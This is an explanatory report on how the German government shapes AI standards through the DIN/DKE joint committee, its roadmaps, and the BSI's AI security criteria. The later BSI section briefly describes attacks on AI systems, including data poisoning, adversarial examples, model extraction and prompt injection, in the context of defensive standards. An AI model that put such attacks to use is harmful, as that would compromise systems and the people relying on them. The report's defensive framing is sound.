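# German government policy and the DIN/DKE joint committee on artificial intelligence

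## What is the joint AI committee, and what can the government tell it to do?

The DIN/DKE joint committee on artificial intelligence, listed as NA 043-01-42 GA, is the group of experts that works out Germany's position on technical standards for AI. It belongs to DIN, the German Institute for Standardization, and DKE, the German commission for electrical, electronic and information technologies, which DIN runs with the engineering association VDE. Both bodies are private, but the federal government has tried to use their work for its own AI policy. It included "setting standards" in its 2018 AI strategy, and the economics ministry (BMWi until 2021, BMWK until 2025, BMWE since) then joined DIN and DKE in a project to draw up a national roadmap for AI standards, according to StandICT.eu's *DIN – German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence*. The reach of this policy is limited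 because the government does not make most of the decisions involved in producing a standard.

### Standards, specifications and laws

The European Union's 2012 standardisation regulation defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standards body has adopted for repeated or continuous use, and "with which compliance is not compulsory". DIN's *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of its information technology committee, describes a further distinction in German practice between standards (*Normen*) and specifications. Before DIN adopts a standard, it publishes a draft, and anybody may object, usually within four months. A specification, such as a DIN SPEC, needs only some form of agreement among the participants, and the degree of agreement varies considerably. Specifications are therefore quicker to produce but less representative.

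Unlike a law, which binds everyone, a DIN standard is only a recommendation, according to DIN Media's *Anwenden von DIN-Normen*. DIN says that the legislature supplies a framework and the users of standards work out the details. Statutes often refer to standards. *Normungspolitisches Konzept* (2009), the German government's policy paper on standards, put the number of standards and specifications then cited in German law at about 8,000.

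Companies have commercial reasons to follow voluntary standards. Common interfaces make products easier to sell abroad and cheaper to develop. Public buyers in Germany use DIN standards in their tenders, so a supplier who ignores them loses orders. EU product law adds a stronger reason, the presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may choose not to follow it, but they must then show by other means that the product complies. As a condition, the European Union (2012) specified that the law should define its essential requirements precisely, so that the standards bodies do not misread them.

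A purely national standard, however good, cannot give a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. A German document on AI quality can still help a company organise its testing or persuade a customer.

### The committee and its working groups

DIN founded the committee in January 2018 and made it a joint committee with DKE in 2021, according to its then deputy chair, Höhndorf (2023), in *KI-Standardisierung auf nationaler und internationaler Ebene*. It covers standards and practices for the tools, processes and fields of application of AI, with attention to the opportunities and risks for society. Gabler (2019), in *KI-Normung und -Standardisierung auf nationaler, europäischer und internationaler Ebene*, counted 36 active experts, when most DIN committees had fewer than 21. By November 2022 the committee had more than 100 experts from business,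 research, public authorities, occupational safety and consumer protection.

Under the committee rules of DIN (2025), a joint committee's two parent committees sign an agreement that names one of them as lead. The other may send experts with full voting rights, who report back to it. The number NA 043 belongs to DIN's information technology committee, so that committee leads the joint AI committee. DKE is formally an external committee of DIN, but VDE employs its staff.

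Anyone can join the committee if an organisation authorises them to represent its interests. Each seat costs €1,350 plus VAT for 2026, and working group seats are charged separately. A start-up that wants one person in the main committee and one in a working group therefore pays €2,700 plus VAT for the year, the same as a large manufacturer would. Officials, professors and staff of public research institutes pay nothing.

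The committee divides its subject among working groups:

- **Quality and test methods** began in March 2022, and Höhndorf's slides show it with a specification on risk across the life cycle of AI systems, DIN/TS 92004. DIN's page *KI-Qualität und Prüfverfahren* now lists the group as dormant.
- **Foundational standards and conformity** handles the European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, according to DIN's project page *Informationstechnik*.
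- **Data** follows a planned European standard on datasets, which appears on DIN's project page *Artificial Intelligence*.
- **Trustworthiness** has taken on some testing work, including an international document on the verification and validation of AI systems, as DIN's project page *Artificial intelligence* records.
- **Applications** follows the group that SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the international bodies ISO and IEC, shares with the ISO committee for financial services, listed on DIN's page *Joint Working Group ISO/IEC JTC1/SC 42*.

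Some AI standards work falls outside the joint committee. In June 2025, DIN set up a separate committee for resource-efficient software and AI, which is preparing a standard on how to account for the resources that AI applications consume.

The joint committee is a mirror committee, so most of its work is forming the German view on drafts from other bodies. It mirrors two committees, SC 42 and JTC 21. DIN's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 Artificial intelligence* describes SC 42 as the focus of the international AI programme. JTC 21 is the joint AI committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, and its brief is more political. DIN's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21 Artificial Intelligence* describes that brief as producing documents that support EU legislation, policies and values, and considering whether to adopt suitable international standards.

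### From a German comment to a DIN EN standard

The planned standard on datasets is an example of the route. It covers how developers collect and prepare data for AI, and how they measure whether the data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. JTC 21 runs the project, and the Data working group handles it in Germany.

A European working group writes the draft. DIN and DKE can appoint experts to it, but under the procedural rules of CEN-CENELEC (2026) those experts serve in a personal capacity. They should know their country's position, mainly so that the draft does not fail later. Germany is officially represented one level up, in JTC 21, where DIN and DKE together send one delegation.

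Once JTC 21 agrees on a text, the national bodies have twelve weeks for public comment and a first vote, a stage called the "enquiry". The German committee has to settle its position during this stage. DIN's rules let it write the German comments, choose the delegation, and decide whether Germany accepts or rejects the standard, and no ministry has to approve these decisions.

The committee decides by consensus, which exists when nobody maintains a substantiated objection. If somebody does, the minutes must record how the committee tried to resolve the objection and why it failed. In justified exceptions, the experts may then vote on the content by simple majority. If this does not settle the matter either, Germany abstains in the European or international vote on that draft.

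A committee that has not reached consensus also may not decide against the unanimous vote of any one stakeholder group, according to KAN's *50th anniversary of the contract between DIN and the German government* (2025). KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, has an interest in this rule, and DIN's own clause on consensus does not mention it. If the rule works as KAN describes, a few safety or consumer experts can veto a position that the companies on the committee want.

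JTC 21 must then decide how to handle each comment. If the first vote was positive and the technical content is unchanged, the draft may go straight to publication. Otherwise the final text goes to an eight-week formal vote, in which countries can no longer attach conditions and must justify a "no" in writing.

Germany's weight in these votes depends on whether CEN or CENELEC leads the project, because the two count votes differently. A standard requested by the Commission also has to go through two counts, one of all members and one of members in the European Economic Area (EEA). CEN and CENELEC introduced this rule to comply with a 2022 EU regulation, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*. The German shares below are calculated from the weights in the 2026 rules and assume that every member votes.

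| | CEN | CENELEC |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 55% of votes cast | Simple majority of votes cast |
| Weighted votes needed | 65%, by population | 71%, by fixed weights |
| Germany's weight, all members | 13.29% | 29 of 412 (7.0%) |
| Germany's weight, EEA members | 18.3% | 29 of 333 (8.7%) |

Germany has the largest population weight in the EEA but cannot block a draft alone. Blocking one in a CEN count takes just over 35% of the EEA population. Germany and France together have 33.3%, and adding Austria would take them past the threshold. In SC 42, each participating country has one vote regardless of size, and about 36 countries were participating in 2023.

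After a positive vote, DIN must adopt the European standard as a national standard with identical technical content, normally within six months, even if Germany voted against it. DIN must also withdraw any national standards that conflict with the new one. The prefix "DIN EN" shows a standard's European origin, and DIN has already reserved such a designation for the dataset standard.

From the day a European project starts, its members accept a "standstill", which bars them from publishing a new or revised national standard on the same subject that departs from the European one. Germany can still publish its own standards on subjects with no European project. European technical specifications normally trigger no standstill, and they do not require anyone to withdraw a conflicting national standard.

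The policy of DIN's information technology committee is to do national standards work essentially only to prepare international proposals. VDE's *Die Zukunft funktioniert nur mit Normen und Standards*, an undated fact sheet, puts the share of German standards projects with a European or international background at 85%. Höhndorf's 2023 list of national AI documents fits this pattern. All nine entries are specifications or VDE application rules, and none is a full DIN standard.

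### What the government can ask for

The state's relationship with DIN is based on a contract of 5 June 1975. The Federal Republic recognises DIN as the national standards body and as Germany's representative in the non-governmental international organisations. In return, DIN must take account of the public interest, give priority to work the government requests in that interest, and run fair procedures that let weaker participants take part. The seat fee is somewhat at odds with this last requirement. The contract did not make DIN a public authority. *Vertrag zwischen der Bundesrepublik Deutschland und dem Deutschen Institut für Normung* (2020), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, cites an earlier government statement that the contract transferred no sovereign powers.

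On paper the government's best lever is section 4. It works like this:

1. The government asks for a standard and asserts a public interest in it. DIN must give the request priority.
2. After consulting DIN, the government may set a deadline. Until it passes, the government holds back from making its own rules on the subject, unless legislation or another public interest requires them.
3. If DIN misses the deadline, it must report, and the government either extends the time or makes its own rule.
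4. If the government makes a rule, DIN must adapt or withdraw any standard that contradicts it, or not publish it.

As far as the research service could tell in October 2020, no government had ever used this power. It would also be poorly suited to AI, because Section 4 gets a German standard onto the agenda, and German standards have the least reach. If a European project is already running, the standstill rule blocks a German one. If a European standard already exists, DIN must publish an identical text under its obligations to CEN and CENELEC.

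Money matters more in practice. With funding from the economics ministry, DIN's information technology committee set up two new committees in 2025, including the one on resource-efficient software and AI. That same year, the information technology committee could not close a gap in its budget and considered giving up the secretariat of JTC 13, the European committee for cybersecurity and data protection. It took the problem to the Deutsches Strategieforum für Standardisierung, a national forum on standards policy, and then received more money. Ministries have long used funding to influence standards work. BMU and DIN's *Vereinbarung über die Berücksichtigung von Umweltbelangen in der Normung*, an agreement under the 1975 contract, committed the environment ministry to keep helping to finance standards work in which it wanted DIN to consider the environment.

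The third way the government can exert influence is by having officials on DIN and DKE bodies. The economics ministry and other ministries have seats on the presidium that sets the principles of DIN's policy, and an economics official sits on the board of the information technology committee. DKE's steering committee had three ministry members when the research service described it. Officials can also join the working committees free of charge, where they can argue, draft text and object. An official who joins the AI committee has one vote among many, but if KAN's account of the veto is right, public authorities that vote together could block a decision.

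The government cannot dictate the content of a standard, instruct the committee how to cast Germany's vote, or change a European text after the vote. It has the right to terminate the contract, as does the other side, but both have waived that right every year since the end of 1976.

Responsibility for AI policy is divided among several ministries with different interests. The economics, research and labour ministries wrote the AI strategy. The interior ministry oversees the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which publishes its own criteria for secure AI. The digital ministry, created in 2025, leads on the AI Act. The economics ministry remains closest to DIN and was still paying for new committees in 2025, after digital policy had moved to the new ministry.

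## How did the federal AI strategy use standards as policy, and what came of it?

The federal cabinet adopted its national AI strategy on 15 November 2018. "Setting standards" is the tenth of the strategy's twelve fields of action and fills about one page. The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) begins that page with the sentence "Those who set the standards determine the market."

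The thinking behind this sentence is mainly commercial. If an international standard matches what German companies already build, they can sell abroad without redesigning their products, while their competitors have to adapt. The government also expected standards to improve quality and security, and so increase public confidence in AI.

But it left most of the work to others. Developing standards, it wrote, is "primarily up to the private sector, not the state", and companies needed to be more active in the committees. The government's own part came down to four commitments:

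- It was "looking at the possibility" of paying for experts, particularly from small firms and start-ups, to take part in international standards work. It had in mind something like its existing programme for trade fairs.
- It would advocate common terms and classifications for AI, for instance for degrees of automation, the ability to learn and the level of risk.
- It would draw up a roadmap for AI standards with DIN, which would also call for a review of whether existing standards still work for products that contain AI.
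- It would start an initiative with business, academia and the standards bodies to represent European interests better at international level. The aim was better coordination, since the rules do not allow countries to vote as a bloc.

None of the four commitments included a funding amount or a deadline, and the first committed the government only to considering action. The roadmap was the easiest to deliver because a ministry can commission one.

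The strategy's chapter on regulation gave standards a second purpose. The government was considering setting up public or private auditors to check the decisions of algorithms, and said this would require standards for audits and impact assessments. It was also considering binding standards for healthcare. These plans fit its wish to make "AI made in Germany" a recognised quality mark, since such a mark has little value unless someone can test the quality.

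### What the 2020 update added

Two years later, the emphasis had moved from markets towards legal certainty. The German Federal Government's *Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz der Bundesregierung Fortschreibung 2020* (2020) cited a study in which only about 6% of the companies surveyed used AI. The government argued that clear rules would reduce users' reservations and make investment safer for companies, and that technical standards could help by creating a presumption of quality that holds up in court.

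The update also promised a programme to implement the roadmap, whose first edition had just come out. The programme was meant to start specific standards projects, deal with the certification of systems that learn, and quickly turn the findings into international standards and test criteria. Its main subjects were security, robustness, transparency and non-discrimination.

The third addition was a stronger quality infrastructure, which is the system of standards, measurement, accreditation, conformity assessment and market surveillance. A standard that requires AI systems to be robust is of little use if no laboratory can measure robustness. The government therefore wanted benchmark tests, reference data and test datasets for checking algorithms. It planned a forum on the quality infrastructure for AI, particularly in healthcare and autonomous systems, where it hoped for faster approvals.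 It also planned a central office to certify AI that the security authorities use.

### Two editions of the roadmap

On 16 October 2019, DIN and DKE started work on the roadmap on behalf of the economics ministry, at an event with more than 300 participants. About 300 experts then worked in seven groups, four on general subjects (basic topics, ethics, quality and certification, and IT security) and three on industrial automation, mobility and medicine.

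A steering group led by the AI researcher Wolfgang Wahlster was responsible for the content. Its members included officials from the economics, research and labour ministries and from BSI, as well as people from Siemens, Bosch, IBM and Microsoft. The group met six times in 2020 and agreed the final recommendations by consensus with the heads of the working groups.

The result was DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2020. Wahlster and the chairman of DIN wrote in their foreword that the roadmap had implemented one of the strategy's twelve fields of action. Peter Altmaier, then economics minister, called it only "a first step". Altmaier's description is more accurate, since the roadmap was one of four commitments.

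In May 2021 a high-level coordination group for AI standardisation and conformity replaced the steering group, with a mandate from the same three ministries. The trade union IG Metall and the civil society organisation Superrr Lab took part in the new group, while the old one had included no trade union. The coordination group sets the direction of the roadmap and pushes for its implementation, but it does not write standards, so a committee must still agree to work on its recommendations.

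The economics ministry also commissioned the second edition. More than 570 experts worked on it in nine groups from January 2022. They added the topics of financial services, energy and the environment, and "sociotechnical systems", which covers how people and organisations work with AI, and examined what the EU's planned AI Act would require from standards. DIN and DKE handed the roadmap to Robert Habeck, Altmaier's successor, on 9 December 2022, and more than 900 people watched the online event that launched its implementation in January 2023, according to DIN's *Standardization Roadmap AI*.

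The first edition made five general recommendations. The right-hand column shows the follow-up listed in DIN's February 2024 progress report, *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der ersten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI*.

| Recommendation of 2020 | Follow-up listed by DIN |
|---|---|
| Data reference models, so that AI systems from different companies can exchange data | The joint committee |
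| A basic security standard for all AI systems | DIN's committee for IT security techniques |
| A quick initial check of how critical an AI system is | ISO/IEC 42005, then a draft |
| A national "Trusted AI" programme for test methods and certification | The project Zertifizierte KI ("certified AI") |
| Use cases as a source of new standards | ISO/IEC TR 24030 |

DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) made six recommendations. DIN reported on them in December 2024 in *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI*.

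| Recommendation of 2022 | Follow-up listed by DIN |
|---|---|
| A conformity assessment and certification programme for trustworthy AI in all sectors | ISO/IEC 42006, then a draft, and the project AICRIS |
| Data infrastructure and standards for data quality | The ISO/IEC 5259 series and a planned international report |
| Treating humans as part of the system throughout its life cycle | Discussion in an ergonomics committee |
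| Specifications for assessing medical AI that keeps learning | Seven entries, including DIN SPEC 92006 on tools for testing AI |
| Safe and trusted AI in mobility, through best practices and assurance | A long list, including ISO/PAS 8800 and DIN SPEC 92005 |
| Data standards and modelling techniques for efficient, sustainable AI | A long list, including DIN EN ISO/IEC 22989 |

These lists are weaker evidence than they look. Many of the entries are international documents that dozens of countries work on together, and a German recommendation on the same subject may not have prompted any of them. For two of the 2020 recommendations, DIN names only a committee and no document.

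Certification is central to both editions. In 2020 DIN and DKE warned that AI lacked reliable quality criteria and test procedures, and asked for a national programme to develop them. In 2022 the first recommendation was again to "develop, validate, and standardize" a certification programme. One project had worked on certification in the meantime, but the basic task remained unfinished.

### An example: how good must a machine translation be?

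The first edition uses machine translation to show how standards and regulation could work together. It sorts uses of translation software into a five-level pyramid by how much harm a bad translation could do. More dangerous uses face stricter controls and need a higher minimum score.

| Level | Example of use | Control | BLEU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private emails and chats | No special measures | No minimum |
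| 2 | Public news portals and blogs | Disclosure to supervisors, audits, checks afterwards | Above 35 |
| 3 | Technical operating manuals | Also approval in advance, for example | Above 40 |
| 4 | Contracts and doctors' letters | Also continuous supervision | Above 45 |
| 5 | Witness statements in court | Prohibition | – |

BLEU is a common measure of translation quality. It compares the word sequences in a machine translation with those in human translations of the same text and gives a score of up to 100. DIN and DKE described 15 as a very bad score and put the best systems of 2020 at just over 45.

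Suppose a manufacturer wants to translate its operating manuals with software that scores 42. Manuals are on level 3, where the minimum score is 40, so the software can go forward for approval. A law firm could not use the same software for contracts. In 2020 only the best systems would have scored high enough for contracts, and no score would have been high enough for a witness statement.

This scheme is attractive because it separates a political question from a technical one. Lawmakers would decide how much risk is acceptable in a courtroom or a hospital, and a standard would specify how testers measure the quality of a system.

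Setting a minimum score only works if the measure captures the errors that matter, and DIN and DKE acknowledged that BLEU, the translation measure, does not. A misplaced "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence while hardly changing the sequence of words, so a system could score above 45 and still produce a doctor's letter with a dangerous mistake. Translation was also a convenient example because it had an established measure. For many other uses of AI, the experts would have had to develop one first.

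### What became of the criticality check

The third recommendation of 2020 was an initial criticality check to determine whether a system needed any control at all before anyone applied a pyramid like this. It was aimed at systems that learn and make decisions about people, their belongings or their access to scarce resources. Developers would follow a short standard procedure to find out, with legal certainty, whether their system had to meet requirements for transparency and traceability. Developers of harmless systems would have benefited most, because they could have stopped there.

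The joint committee's closest result is DIN/TS 92004, the risk specification from its working group on quality and test methods. The group began the project in May 2022. DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024) lists the document as a pre-standard published in July 2024.

DIN/TS 92004 is for developers, providers and operators of systems that include machine learning. It deals with reliability, unwanted bias, and the division of control between humans and the system. For each of these, it lists possible sources of risk and explains how to analyse them. The part on bias, for example, takes the user through these steps:

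1. Identify the groups or individuals that the system might put at a disadvantage, and the characteristics that define them.
2. Analyse and measure the bias in the data.
3. Check whether the system's potential biases matter under laws or regulations.

The document does not cover how to reduce the risks that it helps to find, as DIN notes in the project description.

DIN/TS 92004 is useful, but it is a detailed method for examining one system, whereas the roadmap's criticality check was meant to be a quick way to sort systems. The DIN table of contents has no section on deciding that a system needs no further examination.

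In its February 2024 report, DIN assigned the recommendation for a criticality check to ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard on AI impact assessments that was then still a draft, and not to the German committee's risk specification. So the recommendation led to international work on a related subject, while the German committee produced its risk specification and its working group later became dormant. The AI Act now does part of the sorting by law, because it defines which systems count as high-risk.

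### How much DIN and DKE delivered

The published counts of "needs" in the first edition differ but are compatible. The roadmap itself gives "over 70", and the second edition gives 78. The progress report gives 83 because DIN counts the five general recommendations along with the 78 individual needs. The second edition's own total of 122 consists of 116 needs and six recommendations.

| Addressed to or type | First edition | Second edition |
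|---|---|---|
| Standards bodies | 46 | 88 |
| Researchers | 10 | 14 |
| Legislators | 11 | 9 |
| General notes | 11 | 5 |
| General recommendations | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 83 | 122 |

Only 46 of the 83 items in the first edition called for a standard or specification. Another 11 were for legislators. DIN and DKE could not carry those out themselves, so they responded with a position paper and talks with politicians in Germany and the EU.

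By February 2024, more than three years after the first edition was published, DIN had sorted that edition's 46 needs into four groups, as finished, in progress, in preparation, or carried over into the second edition. The largest group made up 41%, so at most 19 needs were finished. By December 2024, two years after the second edition came out, DIN had sorted its 88 needs into six groups, including one for needs it will not implement. The largest group made up 35%, so at most 31 needs were fully implemented.

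The research needs went to separate projects, including safe.trAIn, on AI for driverless trains, and KI Absicherung, on AI for automated driving. The idea was to bring results into standards work while the research was under way.

The December 2024 report also lists 13 new specifications and new committees on AI in medicine, language processing and non-destructive testing. DIN linked four of the specifications to a published text and the other nine to a business plan. Some deal with central problems in AI, such as measuring a machine learning system's uncertainty or explaining its results. Others are less closely related to AI, including one on digital reporting of surplus food.

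Some other commitments from 2018 also produced results. The government wanted common terminology, and DIN has published DIN EN ISO/IEC 22989, the German edition of the international standard on AI concepts and terms. The government also wanted existing standards reviewed, and DIN ran pilot projects on this for cars, medicine and mechanical engineering.

The results for small companies are less impressive. In February 2024, DIN reported that the roadmap had brought 181 AI experts into standards work, 71 from large companies and 14 from small and medium-sized ones. By December, the report on the second edition counted 346 experts, 109 from large companies and 59 from smaller ones. Only 85 of the 346 had joined a standards committee. The rest worked in groups for a particular specification, ad hoc groups or user circles, which may help produce a DIN SPEC but do not decide Germany's position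 on an international draft.

### Where the money went

The government planned to spend about €3 billion on the AI strategy by 2025, and raised this to €5 billion in June 2020. Both sums were for the strategy as a whole, not specifically for standards. The additional €2 billion was mainly for supercomputers, access to data, AI research centres and their links with regional businesses.

The economics ministry commissioned the roadmaps from DIN and DKE, but the work depended heavily on hundreds of experts who volunteered their time, many of them presumably paid by their employers. This can work for a roadmap, which takes about a year and gives everybody a chance to have their subject included. Writing a standard takes longer, and companies have to pay for their seats on the committee.

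A recommendation could go unimplemented even with the support of three ministries. DIN's information technology committee gives the most weight to market relevance when deciding whether to accept a new project. One sign of relevance is whether companies, public authorities and researchers are willing to provide the resources. Meeting a need identified in the roadmap therefore required somebody to pay for the work, and the government had promised only to look into helping the small firms that were least able to do so.

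## What did the BSI contribute to criteria for secure AI?

Ordinary IT security standards do not cover the following attacks on AI systems, so a company can manage its passwords, updates and firewalls well and still be vulnerable to them. In data poisoning, an attacker slips manipulated examples into the training data so that the system learns the wrong behaviour. An adversarial example is an input, such as an image, changed so slightly that a person notices nothing but the system misreads it. An attacker may also be able to copy the model or reconstruct some of its training data by sending the system many queries and studying the answers.

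Two proposals for closing this gap appeared in late 2020. In the update to its AI strategy, the government promised IT security standards fitted to each use of AI. In the security chapter of their first roadmap, DIN and DKE instead asked for a single basic security standard for all AI systems. None of these standards existed when the BSI published its own criteria on 2 February 2021. As a public authority, the BSI did not need a standards committee's agreement to publish them.

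### The AI cloud catalogue

The BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) sets a security baseline for cloud services that use machine learning. It focuses on cloud services because customers who rent an AI service have to judge how risky it is, but usually cannot see how the provider protects it. Under AIC4, an independent auditor checks whether the provider meets the criteria, and the customer can read the resulting report.

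The criteria cover a service's security and robustness, performance and reliability, data quality and management, explainability, and bias. They apply from development to operation. The *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, BSI's guide to AIC4, explains that BSI has no mandate to judge ethical questions and therefore considers bias only where it affects information security. An AIC4 audit does not establish whether a provider handles personal data lawfully, although one criterion requires the provider to control who can access the data.

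The BSI wrote AIC4 for common techniques such as random forests and deep neural networks, which can classify images or process language. It left reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, for a later revision. But the same guide says that the BSI has decided not to update the catalogue because international work on test criteria is still changing quickly. This gap matters more than it did in 2021 because reinforcement learning has since become a normal part of training large language models.

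AIC4 extends C5, the BSI's older catalogue of minimum requirements for any cloud service. It does not repeat C5's general requirements, so a customer usually needs an audit report on each. In principle, a provider could combine AIC4 with a comparable cloud catalogue instead of C5. The BSI has kept C5 more current than AIC4. KPMG's *Minimum requirements for security of cloud services* describes a new C5 that draws on the planned European certification scheme for cloud services, on ISO/IEC 27001 and on NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive.

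### How an audit works

The BSI allows AIC4 audits that are similar to C5 audits. BSI's *Cloud Computing Compliance Controls Catalogue (C5)*, an older edition, sets out the main parts of such an audit, and the process works roughly like this:

1. The provider describes its service and the controls that protect it.
2. A qualified auditor examines those controls. C5 audits follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, according to the audit firm Rödl's *BSI C5*. The auditor can look at the controls on a specific date (Type 1) or at how they worked over a period (Type 2), as Cyber Compliance Watch explains.
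3. The auditor writes a report, which includes any exceptions to the requirements.
4. The customer reads the report and decides whether the service is secure enough for the intended use.

A Type 2 audit should be more informative for a customer than a Type 1 audit, because a provider can put its controls in order for a single day. AIC4 has no certification procedure, so providers do not receive a BSI certificate after either type of audit. The BSI does not choose the auditors, take part in the audits or receive the reports. It recommends that customers ask for new reports regularly, for instance every year, and analyse them closely. A customer who misses a weakness bears the remaining risk.

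Criterion SR-02 builds on a C5 criterion, OIS-06, which requires the provider to have a systematic process for managing risks. SR-02 requires that process to cover attacks specific to AI systems.

Suppose a company offers hospitals a cloud service that classifies X-rays. To meet OIS-06, the company might already keep a register of risks such as power failures and stolen passwords. For SR-02, it would have to add the risk that somebody could extract patient data from the model. It would analyse how likely and how harmful this is, then introduce safeguards, perhaps by limiting queries from each account. As evidence, it could show the auditor the risk analysis, the decision to introduce the limit, and system logs showing the limit in operation. The hospital would then learn from the audit report how the service is protected and where that protection ends.

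None of this proves that an attack would fail. The BSI says that how far anyone can audit robustness is still an open question. The auditor can confirm that the company thought about the attack and introduced a safeguard, but has less evidence for judging whether the safeguard is good enough.

The problem is greater with explainability, because the provider itself assesses how much explanation its service needs. A provider that decides its service needs very little has little to do. To address this, the BSI requires the audit report to document the need the provider identified, the measures it took and their limits. This helps a bank or hospital with its own AI experts, but a small firm may not be able to tell a good justification from a poor one.

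### From audits to testing

Testing an AI system is a more direct way to check its robustness. Before publishing AIC4, the BSI began working on such tests with Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute for intelligent analysis and information systems. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Kompetenzplattform KI.NRW entwickelt mit Beteiligung des BSI einen Prüfkatalog zur Zertifizierung* (2019) announced that the BSI was taking part in developing a test catalogue for certifying AI. The two organisations later signed a cooperation agreement on test methods that could become a basis for technical standards, according to B2B Cyber Security's *BSI plant KI-Zertifizierung Made in Germany*.

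The project "Zertifizierte KI" ("certified AI") started in March 2021. Fraunhofer IAIS coordinates it, with DIN and the universities of Cologne, Bonn and Aachen as partners, according to DIN's *Certified AI*. The BSI is an associated partner, as are about 25 other organisations from fields such as telecommunications, finance and the chemical industry. The project was due to finish in February 2026, but the partners extended it to December.

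One of its results is a set of tools for finding weaknesses in AI models, including those for factories and mechanical engineering. According to a Fraunhofer release carried by the news service idw, testers first specify exactly where the system will work, then describe the possible inputs with a set of parameters and search systematically for inputs that cause errors. For a camera that inspects metal parts, the parameters might include the lighting, the angle and the size of a scratch. Testers could then find, for example, that the system misses small scratches in dim light, which an average accuracy score could hide.

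The BSI and Fraunhofer were already working on a test catalogue in May 2019, almost five months before DIN and DKE started on the 2020 roadmap. DIN therefore gives the roadmap too much credit when it counts the project as the follow-up to the roadmap's call for a national "Trusted AI" programme. The economics ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia, one of Germany's 16 states, funds the project, so a state largely pays for the federal government's national programme.

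The project has a clear route into standards work. DIN organises "user circles", in which outside organisations discuss the results and try them on real uses of AI, and it intends to bring relevant results into European and international committees. But DIN's project page lists no resulting standard, and its progress report on the second roadmap does not link the project to DIN SPEC 92006, which covers a related subject.

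### Criteria for training data and for banks

In 2025 the BSI turned to more specific problems, this time with the AI Act in mind. The Act requires the training data of high-risk systems to be relevant, accurate and complete, among other things, but developers must still work out what this means for a particular dataset. QUAIDAL, the BSI's series on training data quality, turns these requirements into building blocks, practical measures, and metrics and methods, according to Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025). The German draft has ten quality criteria and 143 metrics and methods. heise online's *Data quality* notes that the draft focuses mainly on documentation and data management.

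QUAIDAL covers many of the same topics as the planned European standard on datasets. The standstill rule that binds DIN does not apply to the BSI, so the BSI can publish criteria on the subject at any time. This helps developers who need guidance before the European standard is ready, but they may have to redo some of their work afterwards.

The BSI's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, published on 2 June 2025, covers testing in more detail. For each subject, it suggests methods and tools, some for testing the system itself and others for examining its documents, and describes a process for applying them. *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, by the security firm usd, lists robustness, data quality and IT security among the subjects, and also describes a separate BSI catalogue for public administration. The BSI wrote the finance criteria in English because it wanted banks and insurers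 throughout the EU to use them.

### The European cybersecurity standard

Germany never got the basic security standard that DIN and DKE proposed in their first roadmap in 2020, and DIN's progress report lists no document that came out of the proposal. The closest equivalent is a European standard on cybersecurity for AI systems, which JTC 21 began developing in November 2024, according to DIN, because the European Commission had requested standards for the AI Act.

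The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is for high-risk AI systems, though providers of other systems can use it too. It takes a provider through these steps:

1. Describe how and where the system operates, and which parts of it need protection.
2. Identify its weaknesses and the attacks that could exploit them.
3. Determine which of the resulting risks matter.
4. Choose measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attacks.
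5. Test the system against the attacks, and document the results.

The draft gives measures against data poisoning, manipulated models, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model itself. It also has a section on generative AI and defines prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the system later reads. Its tests include red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider can use another and justify this in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible in a field that changes quickly, but it gives providers some room to justify avoiding difficult measures.

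The draft resembles AIC4 in leaving conventional cybersecurity to other standards, much as AIC4 leaves it to C5, and in adding attacks on AI to the provider's existing risk management, as SR-02 does. JTC 21 might have divided the subject this way without copying the BSI, since the division is a sensible one. When the draft cites a source for its definition of an attack, it cites the draft international standard ISO/IEC 27090, not a BSI catalogue.

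Citations would not reveal everything, because a BSI expert could persuade a working group to adopt an idea without anybody recording where it came from. Ongoing standards projects are confidential, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), so an outsider cannot follow a criterion from one draft to the next. The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission for more transparency in how AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The documented links are between organisations: the BSI had a seat in the steering group of the first roadmap, and it works with DIN in "Zertifizierte KI". These links gave the BSI opportunities to influence standards, but they do not show that a particular criterion ended up in one.

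The joint committee's working group on applications handles the draft in Germany. The European enquiry began on 7 May 2026, and DIN (2026) took public comments until 15 July. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 30 July, exactly twelve weeks after the start, as the deadline in Denmark, whose standards body runs the secretariat of the European drafting group. So the German committee had about two weeks after its own deadline to settle its position.

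Comments may have had little effect on the first version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary fast track for AI standards. If the enquiry result is positive and the formal vote is skipped, JTC 21 addresses the comments only in the next version. If the cybersecurity draft takes this route, the best time for the BSI to influence it was before May 2026.

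| | AIC4 | European cybersecurity standard |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The BSI | A working group of JTC 21 |
| Agreement | The BSI decides and invites feedback | Public enquiry and a weighted vote of national members |
| Timing | Published in February 2021 | Begun in November 2024, public draft in May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
| Scope | Cloud services that use machine learning | High-risk AI systems, and others if the provider wishes |
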